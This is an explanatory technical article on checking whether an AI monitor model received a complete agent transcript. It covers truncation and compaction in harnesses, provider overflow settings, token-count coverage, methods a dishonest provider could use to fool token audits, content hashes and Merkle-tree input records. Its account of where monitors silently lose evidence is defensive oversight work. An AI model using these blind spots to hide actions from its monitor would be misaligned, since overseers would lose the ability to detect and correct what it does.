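# Verifying how much of an agent transcript a monitor model actually received

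## What can be lost between an agent's run and its monitor?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a shell or a web browser, over many steps. The model only produces text. The code around it, called the harness, runs the model's commands, puts the results into the next prompt and usually records the run in a transcript. The transcript contains the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and, where the developer has access to it, the model's reasoning. Companies and researchers often give the transcript to a second model, the monitor, and ask it whether the agent did anything that needs attention.

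In practice, a transcript can be too long for the monitor to read at once. A language model reads text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. OpenAI's *Conversation state* counts the input, the output and the model's reasoning toward this limit, so a monitor's reasoning leaves less room for the transcript. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the newer Claude models have a window of a million tokens and the others have 200,000. In an explanation of how its coding agent Codex works, OpenAI notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the window.

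Software therefore sits between the transcript and the monitor and makes the text fit. Preprocessing is the name for all of its steps: filtering, splitting, summarizing and truncation, which means dropping part of a text so that the rest stays under a limit. The exact text that the software finally sends for one judgment is the monitor input. A run passes through five stages on its way to a verdict:

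1. The run itself: what the agent did and what its tools returned.
2. The stored transcript: what the harness wrote down.
3. The preprocessed text: what remained after filtering, cutting, splitting or summarizing.
4. The request: what the monitoring code sent, which is the monitor input.
5. The processed input: the tokens that the monitor model actually took in.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. One of the agent's commands prints 40,000 tokens of log, and a line near the middle shows that a script opened a file of passwords. That line can disappear at any of the four transitions.

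### From the run to the stored transcript

Harnesses often keep only part of what a tool prints. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* advises developers who build their own harness to limit each tool response to 10,000 tokens, keeping the first and last 5,000 and inserting a short note between them that gives the number of tokens removed. In the example, the harness would drop the middle 30,000 tokens of the log, including the password line. The agent's own model would never receive that line either. The transcript could then accurately record what the agent saw and still leave out what its command did.

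From the note in the gap, a later reader can at least see that text is missing. Pydantic's *Tool output limits*, from the documentation of a Python toolkit, describes three ways to shrink a long output: truncate it, summarize it, or save the full copy elsewhere and let the agent read slices of it. All three leave a note, but only the third preserves the original. After a cut or a summary, the note includes an instruction for the agent to run the tool again, which is little help to a monitor reading the transcript a day later, because a second run might print something different.

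According to OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, which covers the company's interface for hosted agents, the customer API does not indicate whether a command's output has been truncated. A company that builds its transcripts from that API could store a truncated output with no field showing that it was truncated.

Two copies of the same event can also differ. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can send a copy of each tool result to outside programs such as audit loggers. LangChain's *HOOK TOOL OUTPUT LIMIT* describes a setting that keeps these messages small by capping the length of the tool output, while the arguments of the tool call are sent in full. An audit log built from these copies would contain the agent's full request but might contain only part of the result.

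Long runs often require compaction, which replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary so that the agent can keep working. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, the default threshold is 90% of the context window. Inspect keeps the system and input messages and summarizes the rest, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. OpenAI's version for Codex developers returns an encrypted item for use in later requests. A harness that logs every message as it arrives loses nothing to compaction, but one that saves only the compacted conversation would store a summary, or an item that an outside monitor cannot read, in place of the early part of the run.

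### From the transcript to the monitor input

The people who run the monitor make the next cuts, mostly on purpose. Inspect Scout, a library for scanning stored transcripts with a model, offers the usual options. By default it removes system messages, which contain the agent's standing instructions, and the user can also remove reasoning or tool calls and their outputs, according to Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools*. In the build example, if a system message had forbidden the agent to touch the password file, a monitor on default settings would receive the record of the agent opening the file but not the rule against it. The default prompt in Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* introduces the text as a transcript and doesn't mention what the filter removed.

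If the transcript is longer than the monitor's window, the same library splits it into segments that fit within 80% of the available context. The monitor answers the same question about each segment independently, and a rule then combines the answers, for instance "yes" if any segment produced a "yes". The monitor receives all the text this way but never judges it all at once, so it doesn't get an instruction in the first segment together with its violation in the fourth. If the harness compacted the run, the library by default merges the messages from before and after each compaction. The setting "last" instead uses only the final stretch, so the monitor doesn't receive the early part of a long run.

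Fixed length limits are common too. *StopLoss* (2026), a paper on small monitors that predict when an agent will fail, uses up to three recent steps as input. The preprocessing code cuts each action to 700 characters and each observation to 900. If the result still exceeds 1,600 tokens, the code removes text from the middle and marks the omission. It rejects any input that is still too long after that. These rules shorten the transcript severely, but someone who had both the rules and the transcript could work out exactly which characters the monitor should have received.

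Nobody can do the same with a summary, because a model selects what goes into it and may select differently next time. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used summaries so that one model could form hypotheses about how agents changed over the course of training. A model first summarized each run from about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then reduced batches of 36 summaries to about 10,000 tokens each. Each batch covered about 1.8 million tokens of transcript, so the text shrank by a factor of 180. This may be quite adequate for finding broad trends, which was the purpose. But a single line about a password file would reach the final text only if the model kept it in both rounds, and the model had no particular reason to keep it.

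### From the request to the model

Text prepared for a monitor may never be sent. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of ways to detect sabotage by agents, included a test in which agent models scored the steps of their own runs. For 228 steps by one model, Nemotron-3 Ultra, the monitor prompt alone exceeded the context window of 262,144 tokens, so the researchers did not send those steps and they have no score. All 228 came from honest runs, so the evaluation covers fewer steps of that model's longest honest runs. The researchers reported the gap, but a production system that logs only verdicts would have no record of the skipped steps.

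When an overlong request is sent, the result depends on the provider and often on a single setting. Anthropic, the reference for OpenAI's Ruby library, and Cohere's *Chat (V1)* describe the current rules at three providers.

| Provider and setting | What happens to input that exceeds the window |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, every model | The request fails with an error |
| OpenAI, "disabled" (default) | The request fails with an error |
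| OpenAI, "auto" | The service drops items from the beginning of the conversation |
| Cohere, "OFF" (default in most cases) | The request fails with an error |
| Cohere, "AUTO" (default only with connectors, a deprecated search feature) | The service drops parts of the chat history and documents, and reorders the rest by relevance |
| Cohere, "AUTO_PRESERVE_ORDER" | The service drops parts of the chat history and documents, and keeps the order |

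The defaults are mostly reassuring because an error, though a nuisance, is visible, and text is usually cut silently only when someone has chosen an automatic setting. That setting is tempting for long transcripts, which would otherwise stop a monitoring job. With OpenAI's "auto", a monitor that receives a run as a series of items would lose the oldest ones first, and those usually include the user's original request. Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* explains that "AUTO" breaks documents into chunks, ranks them by relevance and drops the least relevant until the text fits. Relevance may be a bad guide for monitoring, since one odd command in a long, ordinary session could rank low because it has so little to do with everything around it.

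The name of a setting is also weak evidence of what was removed. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation* gives an earlier description of "auto", in which the service drops items from the middle of the conversation. In the newer description, it drops them from the beginning. A log entry of "truncation: auto" does not show which behavior applied. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reported that "auto" was cutting anything above about 75,000 tokens down to about 72,000, far below the documented limit. This is a single unconfirmed report, but a customer could hardly rule out such a fault by reading the documentation.

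Anthropic's rules have also changed. The August 2025 version of its guide *Understanding the context window* said that models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet on would return an error "rather than silently truncating the context", which implies that earlier models did truncate silently. Even now, a model may not receive every part of an accepted request. On older Claude models, Anthropic strips the reasoning blocks of earlier turns when a caller passes them back. Newer models can also run out of context window while answering. The reply then stops with a code for that condition, and a monitor may not have reached its verdict.

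A monitor can also miss part of a transcript when it runs on one's own hardware instead of a provider's. Ollama, a program for running models locally, sets the default context window based on the graphics card's memory: 4,000 tokens below 24 GiB, 32,000 from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256,000 above that, according to Ollama's *Context length*. The same monitor with the same code could receive the whole 40,000-token log on one machine and at most a tenth of it on another.

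### Why the loss is silent

A language model that is asked a yes-or-no question about a transcript answers from the text it received, and it cannot compare that text with parts of the transcript it never received. A result from the scanner that Meridian Labs documents consists of a value, an answer, an explanation and references to particular messages. It does not include how much of the transcript the model received.

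An accident in a recent experiment shows how convincing a monitor's verdict can be. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) ran customer-service agents through 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations. In some of them, a second model, the verifier, checked the evidence before the agent changed a customer's data. The verifier received only a digest of the conversation, made up of the first 800 characters of each of the latest 20 messages. If the digest exceeded 6,000 characters, it was cut to 8 messages.

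In one retail conversation, the agent drafted a legitimate change to an order and the verifier rejected it five times. The last four times, its reason was that the order's pending status "is not confirmed by the conversation". The full record did contain the status, at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, but the verifier's copy was cut at 800 characters. In another conversation, the digest shrank and lost the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, and the verifier then rejected valid requests on the ground that the customer had not authenticated. Tool results were often cut, since 59.4% of those in retail were longer than 800 characters. How much these cuts affected the overall results is unknown, because Im confirmed the mechanism only in episodes traced by hand.

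The verifier was right each time, given the input it received. Its reasons were specific and plausible, and they read like findings about the customer, with nothing to suggest a software fault. Im later found the same kind of defect in the program that prepared material for the human annotators, and fixed it before they began. People are evidently no more able than models to notice a missing passage when nothing marks the gap.

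These errors at least produced refusals, which someone could investigate. An error is harder to find when the missing passage is the suspicious one, because the monitor then reports no concern and few organizations have time to investigate those verdicts.

### Three claims about monitoring

"We monitor our agents" can mean that their runs reach a monitor, that the monitor receives each full run, or that it makes good use of what it receives. A system can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

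In March 2026, OpenAI said that it used GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor 99.9% of its staff's internal coding agent traffic, and that the rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups. It said the monitor gets the full conversation context, meaning everything the agent saw and did, including its tool calls and written reasoning. More severe cases go to people for review within 30 minutes.

The 99.9% figure measures reach. A company could truthfully report it while sending the monitor only the last tenth of every transcript. The statement about full context rules this out, but it isn't quantified. There is no particular reason to doubt the statement, but an outsider cannot check it from the account itself, and even the company's own engineers could confirm it for a given verdict only if their software had recorded what it sent. The unsent steps in *Telling FIBS* are a shortfall in reach, since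 the monitor received nothing for them, while the digest in Im's experiment is a shortfall in content.

Complete input does not guarantee a good verdict. Im also used a separate judge model to grade finished conversations, and 57 of the 120 human-labeled conversations were longer than the judge's input limit. When Im reran the judge on the full text, its agreement with the human labels rose by at most 0.02. In 11 conversations, the agent had made a change that the rules forbade. The judge passed all 11 on the shortened text and 10 on the full text, so truncation was not why it failed.

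*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that models can miss evidence even when it is in their input. Nine models had to spot sessions in which an assistant had revealed another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address, so the input contained all the evidence needed. A 20-line program caught every case, but the models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall also decline as the number of tokens grows.

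This is a fair argument for sending monitors less text, and many teams shorten the input for that reason or to save money. That doesn't justify being vague about what they send, because accuracy measured on complete transcripts is weak evidence of how well a monitor performs when it gets only the first 800 characters of each message.

### What can be checked

The claim about content is the easiest of the three to check mechanically, because the check compares two texts. It tests whether the monitor input matches the stored transcript or a declared reduction of it. A reduction is declared if someone has written down what the preprocessing does in enough detail that another person can tell an intended omission from an accidental one. The *StopLoss* limits easily meet this standard, but a digest with an 800-character cut that nobody remembers does not, even though the number is in the code.

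A check that the monitor received the whole transcript does not show that the transcript records everything the agent did. In the build example, the harness dropped the password line before storing anything, so the line would be missing even if a check confirmed that the monitor received every character of the transcript. Only a record from another source, such as the machine that ran the command, could recover the line.

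## What do token counts show about a monitor's input?

The cheapest check on a monitor's input compares its length with the length of the transcript. Companies that sell access to language models mostly charge by the token, so their responses normally include a count of the input tokens. If the transcript is much longer than that count, text is missing. The check has four steps:

1. Count the tokens in the stored transcript with the monitor's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.
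2. Count the fixed prompt, meaning the instructions and questions that go with every transcript.
3. When the monitor has answered, read the input count that the provider reports.
4. Subtract the fixed prompt from that count and divide by the length of the transcript.

The result is the coverage:

coverage = (reported input − fixed prompt) ÷ transcript tokens

Suppose a transcript has 412,000 tokens and the fixed prompt has 3,000. A monitor that received everything would have an input of about 415,000 tokens. If the provider reports 200,000, then 197,000 came from the transcript, so the coverage is 197,000 ÷ 412,000, or 47.8%. The other 215,000 transcript tokens never reached the monitor. Because 200,000 is a round number, the cause may be a limit set in the monitor's configuration.

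Low coverage can be intentional. A team that deliberately removes system messages will never reach 100%, but it can check whether the shortfall matches what it meant to remove. Tracking coverage works best for catching large, unplanned losses, such as those from OpenAI's "auto" setting. OpenAI now marks that setting as deprecated and says that on some models trimming can begin early, because the service first reserves room for the longest possible answer. This might explain the early cuts a developer reported on the company's forum. A customer who tracked coverage would probably have noticed them without knowing the cause.

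### What blurs the comparison

The same text has different lengths under different tokenizers. According to Anthropic's *Token counting*, its newer models use a tokenizer that produces roughly 30% more tokens than the one used before Claude Opus 4.7. If someone counted a transcript with the old tokenizer and the monitor was a newer model, the monitor could receive only about 77% of the text and still appear to have 100% coverage. Anthropic's free counting service avoids this by using the tokenizer of whichever model the caller names.

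Some counting services don't use the provider's tokenizer. DeutschlandGPT, a gateway to several providers' models, accepts counting requests in Anthropic's format, but its *Count message tokens* explains that the gateway never calls the provider's tokenizer and returns a local approximation, even for Claude. A team using such a gateway would be comparing an estimate with a measurement, possibly without knowing it.

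Providers also add tokens that the customer didn't write. OpenAI's count includes formatting tokens for message roles and boundaries, which a tokenizer on the customer's machine can miss. In an example from Google's *Counting tokens*, a sentence is counted as 10 tokens before sending and 11 in the response. One extra token makes little difference in a long transcript sent as a single block of text. But if a transcript were sent as 1,000 messages with, say, four formatting tokens each, the extra 4,000 tokens could hide the loss of several tool calls.

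Measuring this overhead is better than guessing it. The team can count the complete request with the provider's service, count it again without the transcript, and use the difference as the transcript's length. OpenAI describes its count as exact, while a 2025 version of Anthropic's guide called its count an estimate that might differ slightly from actual use. Running the check on a few dozen transcripts known to have arrived whole would show how much the count differs from actual use.

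Caching causes bigger errors. It lets a provider reuse work already done on the beginning of a prompt, which makes repeated questions about a long text cheaper. The model still answers from the cached text, so those tokens should count toward coverage. In an example from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a user asks about *Pride and Prejudice* twice. The second response lists 188,086 tokens as read from the cache and only 21 as "input_tokens". Someone who took "input_tokens" to mean the whole input would conclude that the model received almost none of the novel.

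For Claude models, the total input is the sum of the fields for fresh input, cache writes and cache reads, according to Anthropic's description, which the software company Glitch9 reproduces in its documentation. It is easy to mistake the input field alone for the total. A thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Discrepancies between cursor-CLI `usage` and billing*, concerns a record with an input field of 7 and a true total of 187,033.

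Google's prompt count, by contrast, already includes cached tokens. Adding them again counts them twice, as the code editor Zed did until Syvokon fixed it in *agent*. Double counting is the more dangerous error for monitoring because it overstates coverage. A monitor that received half a transcript, all of it from the cache, would seem to have received the whole. Strands Agents' *Usage*, from the documentation of an agent toolkit, gives a simple test for a single call. If input plus output equals the reported total, the input already includes the cached tokens.

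OpenAI's records also list cached tokens as a detail of the prompt count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample that shows this.

| Provider | Count before sending | Cached tokens in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Uses the tokenizer of the model named | In separate fields, which the customer must add |
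| OpenAI | Includes formatting tokens | Listed as a detail of the prompt count |
| Google | One token below the reported count in its example | Already in the prompt count |

According to LangChain4j's *Class GoogleGenAiTokenUsage*, the input token count for Google's Gemini models excludes tool results sent back to the model, but the total includes them. The input count therefore needs one more correction when a Gemini monitor uses its own tools.

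Browser agents' transcripts often contain screenshots, which also count toward the token total. In one example in Anthropic's guide, an image and a short question together count as 1,028 tokens. At that rate, preprocessing that dropped 20 screenshots would leave a gap of about 20,000 tokens. But OpenAI's count depends on an image's size and level of detail, so two different screenshots of the same size would normally have the same count. Anthropic's *Count tokens in a Message* also says that quoted passages attached to citations do not count as input when the caller sends them back, so coverage could fall slightly below 100% with nothing missing.

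If the preprocessing splits the transcript over several calls, each call repeats the fixed prompt, so the calculation must subtract that prompt's tokens once per call. Overlapping segments and retries also raise the total. In Anthropic's toolkit for agents, several messages from one turn can share an ID, and *Cost tracking* tells developers to count each ID only once.

Some commercial services also make calls that the customer cannot inspect. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes services in which several agents exchange messages and the customer receives a single bill. If a monitor worked this way, a reported input of 415,000 tokens could be the sum of four agents' inputs of about 104,000 tokens each. It is safer to calculate coverage separately for each call, against the segment it was supposed to contain.

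### Losses that the count does not reveal

If counts differ for harmless reasons, the check needs some tolerance. A tolerance of 0.5% would allow 2,060 missing tokens in the 412,000-token transcript. A missing 300-token tool call, which is long enough to contain a command that deletes a database, would leave coverage at 99.9% and pass the check. In a 40,000-token transcript, the tolerance would be 200 tokens and the same omission would fail. A percentage therefore allows the largest omissions in the longest transcripts, which are also the most likely to be cut. A fixed allowance, based on the differences in complete test inputs, makes more sense. For plain text sent in one block, it could be close to zero.

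Even an exact match shows only that the monitor received the right amount of text. If a bug sent one segment twice and left out another of the same length, total coverage would still be 100%. The counts would also match if a filter replaced a suspicious command with a harmless note of equal length, or put the messages in the wrong order. Detecting these changes requires comparing the text itself, for instance through content hashes.

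The count can also be for the wrong text. If one part of the monitoring code logs an input of 415,000 tokens and a later part trims the request to 200,000, the log overstates what the monitor received. A counting service has the same weakness, because it estimates the count before the request is sent, and the code can still change the request. The number in the formula should come from the provider's response to the call that produced the verdict.

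It is a similar mistake to measure the transcript's length after the code has filtered and cut it, because coverage will then be close to 100% whatever the code removed. In Im's customer-service experiment, the verifier received the whole digest, so the missing text would have shown up in a comparison with the full conversation but not in one with the digest.

### Can the reported number be trusted?

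The discussion so far assumes that the provider's count is correct, but customers usually cannot confirm it independently. Researchers have studied this problem because a provider that charges by the token earns more if it reports more tokens, and much of what it charges for is reasoning that the customer never receives. The studies show how a dishonest provider could misreport the count, but they do not show that any provider does.

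*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an audit for hidden reasoning. The provider uses a model the auditor chose to turn each reasoning token into a list of numbers that serves as its fingerprint. It hashes each fingerprint, combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left, and gives that final hash to the auditor. The provider cannot then change a token without changing the final hash. The auditor requests a random sample of fingerprints, along with the neighboring hashes, and checks that they produce the same final hash.

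This would not stop a provider from filling the set with junk, so CoIn also uses two small neural networks to score whether the sampled tokens fit the passage around them and whether the passage fits the final answer. In the experiments, the audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but 40.1% when the provider had forged only 10% of the tokens.

PALACE, a method from Wang and colleagues, requires less from the provider. A model is trained on examples that the provider supplies, then predicts the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer. The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true length, and one of their reported accuracies was 63.81%. That may be accurate enough to detect a grossly inflated bill, but a monitoring team would learn very little from an input count with that margin of error.

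A different problem arises even when the customer receives the full output. A model can write "Morocco" as one token or as three, and the text looks the same either way. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a test for providers that report the longer version. The auditor sends one prompt after another and estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write each answer. The difference between the reported and the estimated number is the evidence, E. A running score starts at 1, and after each answer the auditor updates it:

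new score = old score × (1 + λE)

Here λ sets how much weight each answer gets. The auditor flags the provider if the score rises above 20, a threshold that keeps the chance of flagging an honest provider below 5%. For example, with λ at 0.01 and a steady excess of five tokens, the score grows by 5% per answer and passes 20 after 62 answers. In the experiments, the test caught misreporting after fewer than about 70 answers. The test requires the model's probabilities for each next token, which the provider of a closed model would have to share with the auditor.

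In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed how a dishonest provider could pass all three audits. They call the weakness a proxy gap, meaning that the auditor checks something related to the true count that can be right even when the count is wrong. CoIn checks whether the reasoning looks relevant, and repeated passages still do, so a provider could repeat genuine reasoning and inflate the count by an average of 1,469% without detection. With PALACE, a provider could plant misleading examples in the training data and raise the predicted length by an average of 247% in the targeted cases.

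The sequential test checks whether the reports are consistent over many answers. A provider could offset a few large over-reports with many small under-reports and still inflate the total by 50.85%. The test multiplies its evidence, so many small reductions in the score can cancel one large increase, even though the tokens on the bill do not cancel out.

Better scoring would make cheating harder, but in each case the auditor depends on evidence that the provider controls. When the auditor picked CoIn's scoring model only after the provider had committed to its reasoning, the share of fabricated passages that passed fell from 73% to at most 28%. The strongest defense that Hoque and colleagues discuss is a counter inside protected hardware, which signs its result. They did not build one, and they note that padded reasoning would still get a valid signature, because a counter cannot detect whether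 the model produced the text.

### Signed receipts

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) goes further with TokenProv, a system of signed receipts. It tracks each call from the customer's harness to a broker, which chooses a provider and may rewrite the prompt, and then to the provider. At each handoff, the sender and receiver both sign a record. The provider's receipt links the input it accepted to the charge and to separate token counts for fresh input, cache reads, cache writes, reasoning and output. An auditor checks that every accepted call has exactly one receipt and that applying the declared rewriting rule to the original prompt produces the accepted prompt.

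The scheme provides much of what a monitoring record needs. Its receipt covers the input, including the cached part, and the scheme tracks what happened to the text on the way. Unlike an ordinary usage record, it also distinguishes the input the provider accepted from the number of fresh tokens the model finished processing.

In the tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 manipulated submissions, even though their signatures were valid. A simpler system that only authenticated individual records accepted the first manipulated submission in all 100 trials, so signatures alone offer little protection. The added work during a request took 54 to 66 milliseconds. But the inputs had only 2,048 tokens, a tiny fraction of a long agent transcript, and the researchers turned off caching between calls for the speed tests. The timed cryptographic proofs covered the charges and the links between records,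 but not the model's computation. The evidence that receipts can prove what a model processed is therefore still mostly theoretical.

Receipts also depend on the parties having different interests. When the broker and the provider colluded, a record the harness had signed earlier contradicted them, and the auditor rejected all 500 trials. When the harness also colluded, the auditor accepted all 500 because the false records agreed with each other. A company that monitors its own agents with its own model fills all three roles, so its normal arrangement would be the one in which the audit fails.

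### From bills to monitoring records

When a provider reports more tokens than the model processed, both the bill and the monitoring record are wrong. If a monitor processed 200,000 tokens and the provider reported 415,000, the customer would pay for 215,000 extra tokens, and the coverage would come out at 100%. Under-reporting does less harm to monitoring, because it makes the coverage look too low and prompts someone to investigate. The proxy gap also affects monitoring, because coverage measures an amount of text, while the monitoring team wants to know whether a particular text arrived.

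A correct bill, however, doesn't show that the input was complete. If the company's own code cuts the transcript to 200,000 tokens before sending it, the provider will process, report and charge for 200,000 tokens. Every billing audit would pass, and only the comparison with the stored transcript would reveal the loss.

Most of the audits also address a harder problem than a monitoring team faces. They try to estimate output or reasoning that the customer cannot count, or whose division into tokens is uncertain. The team already has the transcript, so it can calculate the expected input count in advance. A provider that wanted to deceive the team would have to report a number close to that count, and random padding would stand out.

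Averages are less useful to the team than to a customer with a billing dispute. Seventy answers may be enough to show that a provider overcharges, and a refund can cover them all. Someone investigating a single agent run needs to know what the monitor received for that run, which good results on other runs don't show.

The team cannot tell from token counts whether the provider counted the tokens before or after the last change to the input. A provider could count a request on arrival, report the expected 415,000 tokens and then pass a shorter version to the model, by mistake or on purpose. Detecting this would require evidence from the computation itself, such as a measurement inside trusted hardware.

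## What do content hashes show about a monitor's input?

A content hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. If a filter replaces a suspicious command with a harmless note of the same length, the token count stays the same, but the hash changes. The widely used SHA-256 function always returns 32 bytes, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits, whether the data is one word or a transcript of a million tokens. Its hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while its hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3, and a reader can't tell from the hashes that the two words are almost identical.

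*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) relies on hash functions that are easy to compute and for which it is infeasible to find two different texts with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible texts than hashes, but nobody has published one for SHA-256. Matching hashes are therefore much stronger evidence that two texts are identical than matching token counts are. A mismatch is less informative, because a missing space and the loss of half the transcript would both produce one.

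### Agreeing on the bytes

A hash depends on the exact bytes of a text. Most harnesses store transcripts in JSON, a text format made up of named fields, and JSON allows many ways to write the same content. These two lines record the same fact about a command:

`{"tool": "shell", "seconds": 4.50}`

`{"seconds":4.5,"tool":"shell"}`

Two copies of the same transcript can have different hashes because they differ in field order, spacing or the way a number is written. A database that reads a transcript and writes it back can easily make such changes. Every comparison would then fail even though nothing was missing, and people would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

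The remedy is canonical serialization, in which both sides convert the data to one agreed byte form before hashing it. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a form for JSON. A program removes the whitespace between elements, sorts the fields of every object by name, writes each number in a fixed way and encodes the result in UTF-8. It leaves lists in their original order, which matters for transcripts because swapping two messages should change the hash.

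Some false mismatches remain. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The two look the same, but the scheme deliberately leaves them as they are, so a program that converts one to the other changes the hash. The scheme also requires software to stop with an error if the text contains invalid Unicode, which truncation can produce. JavaScript counts most emoji as two units, so a cut after 800 units can leave half an emoji at the end.

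Canonical serialization can also cause a false match. JSON numbers in this scheme have limited precision, so the integers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 both become 9007199254740992. If a transcript identified its messages by numbers that long, two different identifiers could produce the same hash. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing such numbers as text.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids JSON's problems by using a binary format with fixed rules for field order and numbers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) treats how events are encoded as bytes as a security matter, because without a fixed encoding, two systems can hash different bytes for what appears to be the same event. An investigator could not tell the resulting hash mismatch from tampering.

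The monitor input is easier to hash because the monitoring code can use the exact bytes of the request just before sending it, with no need for a canonical form as long as the team keeps those bytes. But this hash will never equal the transcript's hash, even if nothing is missing, because preprocessing adds instructions and turns JSON into readable text. The useful comparison is between the input the code sent and the input the declared preprocessing should have produced from the transcript.

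### One hash, a list or a tree

The simplest design uses one 32-byte hash for the whole input and gives a single result, match or mismatch. That is enough for an automatic check that should almost always pass, but it doesn't show an engineer where to look when the check fails.

A list with one hash per message solves this. If message 700 is missing from the monitor's input, its hash is in the transcript's list but not in the input's list. For 1,024 messages, the list takes up only 32,768 bytes. In Im's customer-service experiment, such a list would have flagged every tool result longer than 800 characters, but it would not have shown how much of each one the digest had left out. Storing each message's length beside its hash would show that. The list works only if messages keep their original form, since the hash of a summary of 50 messages matches none of their hashes.

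A Merkle tree, the structure that CoIn uses for its fingerprints, combines many hashes into one while still allowing a check of a single message. For a run of 1,024 messages, a program builds it as follows:

1. It hashes every message, which gives 1,024 hashes.
2. It joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 512.
3. It repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. The ten rounds of pairing give 512, 256, 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

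Changing any message changes every hash above it, up to the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) uses these trees for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. It adds one byte in front of each message and a different byte in front of each pair of hashes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a message.

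Suppose that an outside reviewer has the root and receives message 700. To check that the message belongs to the run, the reviewer also needs the hash of message 699, the hash that covers messages 697 and 698, the one that covers 701 to 704, and so on up to the one that covers messages 1 to 512. That makes one hash for each of the ten levels:

10 × 32 bytes = 320 bytes

The reviewer hashes message 700, combines the result with the ten hashes in order and compares the final value with the root. The ten hashes are called an inclusion proof. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports measured proofs of 448 bytes in an agent log with 10,000 entries. That is 14 hashes, which matches the 14 levels a tree needs for that many entries.

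A monitoring team that has the whole transcript gains little from a tree. It can recompute 1,024 hashes almost instantly, and the plain list is better for finding a fault. The tree is useful when a reviewer is allowed to see only some of the messages, perhaps because the others contain customer data, or when the log is very large. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, produced a 3 KB proof for one event in a log of 80 million. With a simple chain of hashes, the proof might have been 800 MB.

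### Why inclusion does not prove completeness

An inclusion proof for message 700 shows that the message is under the root, but not whether the reviewer received the other messages. A company could supply valid proofs for 1,023 messages and leave out the one in which the agent opened the password file.

Committing to the number and order of messages would expose a missing message. If the company publishes the number 1,024 together with the root, a reviewer with 1,023 messages knows that one is missing, and the position numbers show which one. Haber and Stornetta described the paper equivalent, a laboratory notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, which is hard to alter without leaving signs. Zhang's log similarly requires each entry number to be one higher than the last.

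The count needs to be explicit because a root does not always determine it. When a batch in Agent Flight Recorder doesn't fill the tree, the software repeats the last entry, so a batch of events A, B and C would have the same root as a batch of A, B, C and C. The system also numbers its events, which would make a repeated one noticeable. The tree in *RFC 9162* does not repeat entries, and verifiers check its proofs against a stated size.

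A reviewer can confirm that nothing under a root is missing by obtaining every entry and recomputing the root. Google's description of such logs calls this a full audit and says a small number of dedicated auditors are expected to do it. Crosby and Wallach offer a shortcut in which whoever adds an event can flag it as important, and the tree carries the flag up to the root as part of the hashes. The log's operator can then return all flagged events with a proof that the branches it skipped contain none. If a harness flagged every tool call, a reviewer could check that a monitor had received all of them without seeing the rest of the run. This depends on the harness setting the flags correctly.

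If someone removes a message before the software computes the root, no proof can recover it. The root is then a correct commitment to the remaining 1,023 messages, so even a full audit would pass.

### A minimal input record

The monitoring code has to store the hashes with the verdict for them to be useful later. The table shows the smallest useful entry, using the earlier example of a 412,000-token transcript and a 3,000-token fixed prompt. The hashes are invented and shortened.

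| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | build-0381 | Links the verdict to one agent run |
| Transcript hash | 9f3c…, 1,024 messages | Reveals later changes to the stored transcript |
| Monitor-input hash | 41d7… | Identifies the exact text the code prepared |
| Preprocessing version | Filter 14, with its settings | Allows someone to rebuild the input |
| Token count | 415,000 | Gives the length reported by the provider |
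| Verdict | No concern | Gives the result that rests on this input |
| Time | December 4, 2026, 14:05 UTC | Dates the judgment |
| Previous record's hash | c20a… | Links the records in order |

With this record, an investigator can check a verdict months later in four steps:

1. Hash the stored transcript and compare the result with the transcript hash.
2. Run the recorded version of the preprocessing on that transcript.
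3. Hash the rebuilt input and compare the result with the monitor-input hash.
4. Compare the length of the rebuilt input with the provider's token count.

Which check fails helps to locate the fault. If the first comparison fails, the transcript has changed since the judgment, or someone serialized it differently. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the code prepared something other than what the declared rules produce. If only the token count is wrong, the loss most likely happened between the monitoring code and the model.

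The second step works only if preprocessing produces the same bytes every time. A prompt that includes the current date breaks this, unless the record also stores the date. If preprocessing includes a summary written by a model, the team has to keep the summary itself. If the code splits a transcript across several calls, each call needs its own record with the segment number and the total number of segments.

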